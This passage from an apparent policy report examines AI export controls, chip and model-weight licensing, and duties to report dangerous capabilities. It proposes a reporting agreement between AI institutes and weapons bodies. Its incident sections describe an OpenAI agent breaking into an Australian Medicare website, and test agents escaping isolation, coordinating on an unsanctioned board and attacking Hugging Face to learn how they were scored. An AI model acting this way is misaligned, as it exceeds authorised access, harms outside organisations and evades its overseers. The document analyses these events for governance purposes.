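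A narrower law might be easier to pass. Congress could leave every testing body where it is and require one official, perhaps the commerce secretary, to decide within 30 days whether to stop a release after CAISI and the NNSA report a dangerous result. The official would have to give reasons, in secret if necessary, and the company could appeal to a judge with the right security clearance. As in the earlier example, a missed deadline should not allow the release to go ahead.

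## Export control of AI chips and models

Export control is the only dual-use regime that controls parts of AI. The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in January 2025 it added the weights of some models to its control list. The US commerce secretary already oversees the licensing system, which can stop a sale and has deadlines for doing so.

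### From the list to the licence

An exporter first checks whether its product is on a government list. The American list gives each kind of item a code and a technical description. For example, 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. A company can usually export an unlisted product without a licence, unless the buyer is under sanctions or the company knows that the product will go into a weapons programme.

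For a listed item, the exporter applies to BIS, names the buyer and the final user, and explains how the item will be used. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend a decision. If they disagree, they can take the dispute through a series of committees and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process. BIS then grants the licence, often with conditions, or refuses it.

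BIS also announces how strictly it will judge each type of application. A "presumption of denial" means it will normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" means the exporter has a real chance of approval. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

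The conditions for those sales show how officials judge an end user. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military or weapons users. It must also describe how the buyer checks its own customers, and list any who will use the chips remotely from countries such as China, Belarus and Cuba. Finally, it must show that the computing power it exports will be no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States, a condition that protects American customers' supply rather than assessing the Chinese buyer.

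### How the lists fit together

The two export-control groups most relevant to AI are the Wassenaar Arrangement, for electronics and software, and the Australia Group, for chemistry and biology. In both, technical experts discuss proposed additions to the control list before the members decide on them. The European Union combines the lists of all four export-control groups in an annex to Regulation 2021/821, and national offices decide on export licence applications. The United States copies the groups' entries into its own list and adds others, including AI chips.

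Australia Group members tell one another when they refuse an export licence. A member that receives essentially the same application is expected to consult the member that refused it before approving it, so a buyer cannot easily get the licence from another member. Wassenaar members also report some refusals, but they are freer to approve a sale that another member has refused.

None of the groups' control lists names general-purpose AI models. CFG found that several lists cover software for developing weapons. These entries might indirectly include an advanced model, but they do not help an official decide which models they cover. The Australia Group came closer to covering AI in 2021, when it added software that lets DNA-assembly machines design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences.

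The Wassenaar Arrangement's experience with hacking tools shows how hard it is to define dangerous software. Its members added these tools to their control list in 2013. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, security researchers protested that it would stop them from sharing information about software flaws across borders. The members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. An entry for AI models that "help with chemistry" would raise the same problem for drug companies.

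### A chip that crosses a border

Chips suit export control well because an exporter can calculate whether a chip is on the control list, without judging what harm it could help someone do. The American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the list.

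Buyers can try to hide where a chip will end up. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance under which an exporter needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary, even in a country that could otherwise receive the chips freely. In November, BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on. Qualifying American-owned users in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

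CFG would prefer to monitor how people use large clusters of chips, since the few hundred that a university might own are not necessarily a security concern. But its 2024 brief found that chips did not yet have the built-in mechanisms for this, such as a way to verify their location or switch them off remotely.

### A chip that stays where it is

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy American chips and let a customer in Shanghai train a model on them.

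A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this freedom by controlling the chips instead of the rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre serving, on a large scale, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for large scale is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200 chips.

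The rule treats data centres as one if their operators have networked them to share work. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold makes sense if the aim is to slow the training of large models in China. It does little about chemical or biological weapons, because someone who wants help with a poison can run a downloaded model on a few rented chips. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of how it uses the chips. A Chinese developer might still stay below the threshold at each of several unconnected data centres, though it would then struggle to train one large model across them.

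Responsibility for the rule is also unclear. BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they have never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS has to grant the licences, enforce the rule and read the public's comments, which are due by 19 January, but if the threshold proves wrong, it can fairly say that others chose it.

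### Weights that anyone can copy

The United States tried to license AI models themselves in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a new code, 4E091, for the weights of "certain advanced, closed-weight, dual-use AI models", according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private. The code covered models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk. BIS left out all published weights. It also left out closed models weaker than the best published one, because a foreign buyer could download the better model for free.

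Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, companies that rent out computing power were also to treat it as a "red flag", a sign that further checks are needed, if a customer from certain countries wanted help training a model covered by the new code.

The government never enforced these controls. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. BIS removed the code for model weights on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

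In June 2026, officials who wanted to stop Fable 5 had a code for model weights, but they had promised not to enforce it. They instead used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one exporter needs a licence for a particular product. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls in this way to AI models and to providing access to them. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

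The letter was hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing advice that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server but cannot download it. Most customers use Claude this way. Harvard Law Review considered whether the department could have given the models a code on the control list instead. A published entry, unlike a private letter, would have let every developer see what the government was controlling.

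The government withdrew the controls on terms that applied only to Anthropic. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Other developers have no such obligations under the letter, even if their models are equally capable.

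Export controls place few limits on the company with the chemistry-capable model. No export control code covers the model's weights, and the company can sell access abroad unless officials send it an individual letter restricting such sales.

### What an AI institute could supply

BIS employs people who understand chips and trade, but it does not test models. S&P Global reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, was asked whether the bureau had made its own analysis before the June letter. Kessler replied that this function sat elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and named CAISI. An institute of this kind could help at every stage of licensing:

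| Stage | What the licensing office needs to know | What an AI institute could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the list | Which abilities merit control | Tests that separate dangerous tools from ordinary ones |
| Classifying a product | Whether this model fits the description | A result for that model |
| Judging an application | Whether the model offers more than a free download | A comparison with the best published models |
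| Setting conditions | Whether the safeguards would hold | Attempts to get around them |
| Reviewing the list | Whether the threshold is out of date | Repeat tests every year |

The comparison with free models may be the most valuable, because refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can download an equivalent. Tests would also help officials find narrow tools that a threshold based on computing power misses, such as a program that designs toxins, which may need far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

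Capability tests are harder to apply, however, because exporters normally classify their own products. A developer can count the calculations it used for training, but it cannot run a test whose questions are secret. The developer could ask BIS for an official classification, and BIS could pass the model to CAISI. But the regulations give BIS 14 days to answer such requests, fewer than the 21 days the invented country's testers had.

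No published rule appears to require BIS to consult CAISI. The 1995 order gives the Defense, Energy and State departments a role in reviewing licence applications, so the Energy Department's nuclear scientists can already comment on them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the same three departments, and other agencies "as appropriate", to help identify emerging technologies that need control. Under the Act, BIS can consult CAISI but does not have to. Kessler also said that is-informed letters follow a different process from licences, so the usual review by other departments may not apply to them.

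BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary could instruct BIS in writing to obtain CAISI's findings before it lists a model or sends a letter about one, and to give reasons if it departs from them. In an emergency, BIS could send the letter first and obtain the findings within two weeks. This would be harder in the European Union, because the AI Office is in Brussels while 27 national governments grant the licences. The AI Office could send its results to the group in which the Commission and national licensing officials already meet.

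Linking CAISI's tests closely to export controls might make developers less willing to cooperate. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) raises the question of how voluntary the government's pre-release reviews are, now that one company's review has been followed by export controls. A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI access to a model may stop if a bad result could prevent it from selling abroad. Congress could solve this by making the tests compulsory. Unless it does, CAISI may have to choose between testing more models and having more influence over what happens to them.

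### Vetoes, open publication and rivalry

Russia can block any new entry on the Wassenaar list, but governments have adopted controls without Wassenaar's agreement. Japan and the Netherlands joined the American restrictions on chip-making equipment in 2023, and in 2025 the EU added quantum computers and other items to its own list after Wassenaar had failed to adopt them. For tools that help with chemical or biological weapons, the Australia Group is a better forum because neither Russia nor China belongs to it. It also requires consensus, but most of its members are governments that already work together on security. Lists agreed without Russia and China do not bind either country, and when national lists differ, a buyer may still find a supplier in a country with looser controls.

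Open publication is a more serious difficulty. Wassenaar and the EU both exempt software that is "generally available to the public", and American rules mostly do the same. A developer that needs a licence to send weights to one foreign customer could avoid the requirement by publishing them. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes how uneven the results can be. Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Opus 4 private and warned that the model might pose a high CBRN risk, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the comparison does not show that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous.

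The report proposes that developers should publish weights only after showing that release is safe enough, with AI institutes developing the thresholds and tests. Export law offers a modest precedent. When the United States relaxed its encryption controls around 2000, it let people publish encryption code online if they emailed the location to BIS and the National Security Agency. For AI, the notice would have to come before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. An American court might strike down a power to forbid publication. In 1999 an appeals court panel found that requiring a licence to publish encryption code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Neither a US notice requirement nor a US ban would bind foreign developers such as DeepSeek.

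Critics also say that export controls serve economic rivalry as much as safety. The evidence largely supports them. In January 2026, BIS made the H200 easier to sell to China, although the chip was as powerful as before. The November rule exempts many American-owned users in the five newly restricted countries, although an American company's customers can misuse a model too. BIS says that the rule protects sensitive American technology from uses that threaten national security, and that the agency wants the world to adopt American technology. China responded to the earlier chip controls by restricting exports of materials that chip makers need.

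Export controls can reduce a danger even if the government imposing them also wants to stay ahead of a rival. Restricting chips may delay a dangerous model in a country whose developers no Western institute can test, and all governments have mixed motives when they control dual-use goods. But rivalry affects which risks the controls cover. They affect Chinese companies most, and they do not stop an American from using an American model to make a poison, because nothing is exported. Chinese officials would also have little reason to share test results with CAISI if BIS could use them to justify tighter limits on chips. The United States could reduce this concern by keeping one list for chips it withholds for strategic reasons and another for weapons-related AI tools, with published criteria that also apply to American companies. The second list would need a domestic law.

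## Who must be told about a dangerous capability or incident

Officials acted against Fable 5 in June 2026 because researchers at another company had bypassed its safeguards and word had reached Washington. An export office, an AI institute or a weapons inspectorate can act only on dangers it knows about, and the developer is usually the first to know. A duty to report obliges the developer to pass that knowledge on. It has six parts:

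| Part | What it settles | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which test results or events a developer must report | It covers only events that injure somebody, so near misses go unreported |
| Reporter | Who must send the report | It leaves out a contractor who ran the test |
| Recipient | Which office receives the report | Nobody there reads it or understands it |
| Deadline | How soon the report is due, and from what moment | The clock starts at discovery, so a company that never looks is never late |
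| Secrecy | Who may read the report and pass it on | The people in danger never hear of it |
| Response | What the recipient must then do | The recipient may file the report and do nothing |

Either a capability or an incident can trigger a report. The first is a test result, such as a model crossing a chemical threshold, and can come before anybody suffers harm. The second is an event, such as an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers. If the trigger is too broad, the recipient will get more reports than it can handle. OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for past misconduct by its agents, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A trigger that caught only one run in a million would still produce 1,000 reports from a billion runs.

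Legislators can get the first five parts right and still leave a jurisdictional gap. Suppose the company with the chemistry-capable model had to send its test results to the OPCW. The chemists there would understand them, but the OPCW would have neither the duty nor the power to act on them. The report might even do harm, because the company could later say it had told the authorities, and governments might assume the OPCW was handling it. Reporting to a body without power closes a gap only if that body must pass the report to an office that can act, and that office must make a decision.

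### Sofi's proposal

In April 2026 Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, proposed compulsory reporting of weapons tests (Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*). Sofi opens with an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, which asked for at least five years' experience in defending against them. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. Sofi argues that people in these jobs do much the same work as international weapons inspectors but answer to a company, which can overrule or dismiss them.

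Sofi also doubts that voluntary precautions will last. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that one company's commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sofi takes this as a reason for rules that bind every developer. Developers would have to submit their CBRN evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to judge them, and permanent channels would link developers to institutions such as the OPCW.

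Compulsory submission would also show which dangers developers neglect. Sofi thinks developers study pandemics closely and pay much less attention to chemical, explosive and radiological attacks. This is a little too sweeping, since Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 included ratings by chemists, but a company that chooses its own subjects can leave out an awkward one. The NNSA and the British laboratory at Porton Down have plenty of weapons experts, though few know how to test AI models, so Sofi's claim that governments have no counterparts of comparable technical depth is less convincing.

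The main weakness is the last step, reporting to an external body. Sofi wants these bodies to have "real authority", but the institution the article discusses most, the OPCW, has none over AI companies. The article also sets no deadline and does not say what the recipient must do after a bad result. The proposal would work better if developers reported to a national regulator with the power to stop a release, as in the earlier worked example.

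### Four objections to sending the results outside

An evaluation showing that a model can help with a nerve agent may contain the help itself, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks a report with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 3 per cent for three recipients and about 86 per cent for the OPCW's 193 member states. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why the model's full answers should stay in one secure room.

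A report could reveal trade secrets useful to competitors or hackers, such as an unreleased product or a weakness in its safeguards. California's legislators addressed part of this problem by exempting developers' reports from the state's public records law, according to a bill text reproduced by Sidley Austin. A government can protect a company's secrets this way without letting the company decide whether to report.

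National classification is harder to get around. Under the Atomic Energy Act, sending an international body an evaluation of a model's warhead designs could be a crime. For nuclear questions, a foreign or international recipient would probably receive at most a verdict. Sofi's single expert body would therefore have to become several, at least for nuclear weapons.

Governments may also disagree about which country's agency or international body should receive the reports. American officials might not want Chinese nationals at an international agency to read about the weaknesses of American models. Europeans worry about relying on Washington, as the dispute over cryptography in December 2026 showed. No choice of recipient will satisfy everyone, but a government is more likely to accept a foreign body's grade if its own experts helped to write the grading criteria.

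### What three laws already require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act has its own reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Events that trigger a report | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Injury or death after tampering with a model or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that evades its developer's controls in a dangerous way | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
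| RAISE Act | Similar events | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, through the Commission |

An incident report in California can be very short. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. An emergency office would learn from them that something had gone wrong, but a chemist could not judge from them how much help a model had given.

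SB 53 also covers some dangers before they cause harm. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. A summary is much less than Sofi wants, because the company writes it and chooses what to include.

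The recipient of an incident report largely decides what happens next. California's emergency office or attorney general may share the report with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but the law does not require either to do so. If California officials forwarded a report to CAISI, it would not have to reply. The attorney general can seek to fine a company for breaking the law, but a fine does not settle whether the model is safe to use.

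The European system is closer to what Sofi asks for than the article suggests, because the AI Office normally receives CBRN assessments before a model goes on sale. The AI Office has power but may not fully understand those assessments. Sofi would prefer to send them to a recipient that would understand them, but that recipient would have no power.

### The Medicare breach

At about four or five in the morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public product, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution. In November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, from which Information Age reconstructed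 the chain:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI; the email is unread |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
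| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness | The team and some of the agency's executives |
| 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials |
| By 24 September | The government announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia. It knew about the incident for at least 29 of those days, though it may not have known for the other 54. Its email then lay unread for about 35 hours, and the news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI institute. The agency's delay is easy to understand, because OpenAI had written about a "security vulnerability", and an official checking a public inbox might well have taken the email for another tip about a software flaw. The news would probably have travelled faster if OpenAI had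 first reported that an AI agent had entered a government system without permission.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Australian ministers were angrier about not being told sooner than about the damage. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He complained to Sam Altman and described the breach in a speech at the UN, while officials looked into three other government systems that might have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

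Services Australia had to repair its own website, and its staff started work within days. But no Australian institution had a clear power to make OpenAI hand over its records or change how it ran tests. Telling the AI Safety Institute sooner would therefore have led to better advice but perhaps little else. The government now plans an AI safety law for 2027.

The American state laws would probably not have helped. Nobody was hurt, so the breach would not have met California's reporting threshold for loss of control, and any report would have gone to an emergency office in California. If California's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before its email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. Even that deadline would have left Australia uninformed for eight weeks, because it runs only from when a company notices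 the breach. A legal requirement for developers to monitor their agents during tests would have saved more time than a tighter deadline.

### Hugging Face and the research exemption

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

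California law is more likely to require a report of this breach than of the Medicare one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards among the incidents the law covers. But the law excludes tests designed to provoke such evasion, and the evasion must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could more easily dispute the increase in risk than claim the exclusion, since the evaluation was meant to measure hacking, not escape. California sued OpenAI, and alleged in November that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

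In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such events. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) describes lawyers who think this exempts the companies' tests. The exemption does not, however, cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent inside somebody else's computer is plainly in the real world. A company could reply that the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody intended the escape. Whether the Act applies may also depend on the model, because the exemption is much weaker for one already on the market.

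The companies' reading fits the text fairly well but would have an odd result. A developer would have to report serious harm caused by a customer's agent, but not the same harm caused by its own test agent, which may have fewer safeguards. Legislators presumably wanted to spare laboratories paperwork over experiments with no outside effects. They could keep that benefit and still end the exemption whenever a test affects an outsider's systems. Computer crime laws apply in either case, but they deal with guilt and do not require a developer to warn the AI Office.

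### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No agent had attacked anyone. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

| Who knew | How they learned | What they did or had to do |
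|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own tests | Restricted access to the findings and brought forward their own switch to newer standards |
| US government, including the NSA | The companies told it | On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive government networks to switch faster |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The US told it through classified channels | Confirmed the discovery on 3 December and kept its existing deadlines |
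| Other governments, banks and website owners | Public warnings that named no algorithm, and in some cases private briefings | Had to decide for themselves how quickly to act |

The companies do not seem to have had a legal duty to report any of this. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton referred to their promises to the White House in September. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the legal status of those promises fairly accurately. The warning still reached people who understood it, unlike OpenAI's first email to Canberra. The companies knew whom to call, the NSA had the mathematicians to check the findings, and Britain and the United States already had a secure way to share them.

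Outsiders cannot check whether the companies acted promptly, because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research on AI and cryptography at the NSA's request, and *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) dates Anthropic's pause to October. If the pause was a response to the findings, the government knew at least a month before it warned the public. It may have had good reasons to wait, since a precise warning would also have told attackers where to look.

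Telling only a small circle also caused problems. On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining public rumours that someone had broken a widely used encryption standard (The Straits Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. At a briefing, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said that questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Britain knew enough to reassure its citizens but could not decide for itself what to tell them.

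Anthropic had handled another finding differently that week. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company showed a theoretical attack on the newer standards to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. Experts could then say publicly that the attack did not threaten systems in use. This resembles the outside review that Sofi wants, but it was voluntary. Publishing was also easier because nobody could yet use the attack.

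The NSA is now considering making this favour a rule, with security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind and a first look for the agency at significant findings. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that many cryptographers distrust the agency, and wants NIST to speak for the government. The distrust is understandable, because an agency that intercepts communications can gain from a weakness that everyone else needs to repair. The United States has an internal process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws, but Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy. If the NSA got a first look with no deadline for warning others, it alone would decide how to respond.

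European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of Europe's security, according to *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026). They would have the same problem if an American developer reported a biological or chemical danger only to the US government. Britain heard about the cryptography because of a close intelligence relationship that most countries lack.

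### Minimum terms for a reporting agreement

An AI institute and a dual-use body could avoid most of these failures by agreeing in advance on how to report to each other. The dual-use body could be a defence laboratory, a National Authority or the OPCW, though the OPCW would have less access to secrets. The terms below are this report's own proposal, and no institutions have adopted them.

| Term | Minimum content | Problem it addresses |
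|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any test result at or above an agreed capability threshold, and any AI agent that enters outsiders' systems without permission, even if nobody suffers harm | The state laws would probably have missed the Medicare breach |
| Contact | A duty desk at each institution, open day and night; if no person answers within four hours, the sender calls a named deputy | An email lay unread for about 35 hours |
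| Deadline | First notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, and a fuller account within seven days | OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach |
| Contents | The first notice gives the model, the kind of danger, its severity, the sender's confidence and who else knows; experts read anything more dangerous at the institute | A full report might leak |
| Passing it on | Either institution may warn the owner of a system under attack at once; other disclosures need the sender's consent, and the sender must answer within 48 hours | Britain had to refer questions to the NSA |
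| Response | Within ten days the recipient assesses the danger in writing and names the office with power to act; the institute sends that office the assessment | A recipient may file a report and do nothing |
| Delay | A decision to withhold a warning lapses after 30 days unless an official with no interest in exploiting the danger renews it | An intelligence agency may benefit from silence |
| Practice | Each institution sends the other two unannounced test messages a year | A duty desk may exist only on paper |

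The time limits are judgements, and two institutions might reasonably choose others. They could also add terms on cost or staff exchanges. Dropping any of the eight terms would leave them open to a problem that occurred in 2026 or one that radiation officials already hold exercises to prevent.

An intelligence service would resist the 30-day limit more than any other term. It would argue, with some justification, that fixing a cryptographic flaw takes years and that an early warning helps attackers first. The limit requires an independent official to review the reasons for secrecy each month, but it doesn't require anyone to publish. The official could keep the method secret while telling the people in danger that they need to prepare.

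An agreement between two institutions cannot impose duties on a company, so a legislature would still have to require developers to report to the AI institute. It would also have to ensure that a developer who reports early is not worse off than one who hides a bad result. For example, it could reduce the fine for an incident reported on time while keeping the power to stop the model.

Suppose AISI and the defence chemists at Porton Down signed these terms, and the company with the unreleased model told AISI about its result on a Friday evening. The chemists would hear by Saturday evening and could grade the answers at AISI the following week. Within ten days they would have to name the office with the power to stop the release. No office has that power under present British law, so they would have to say so in writing, and AISI would have to take that answer to a minister.
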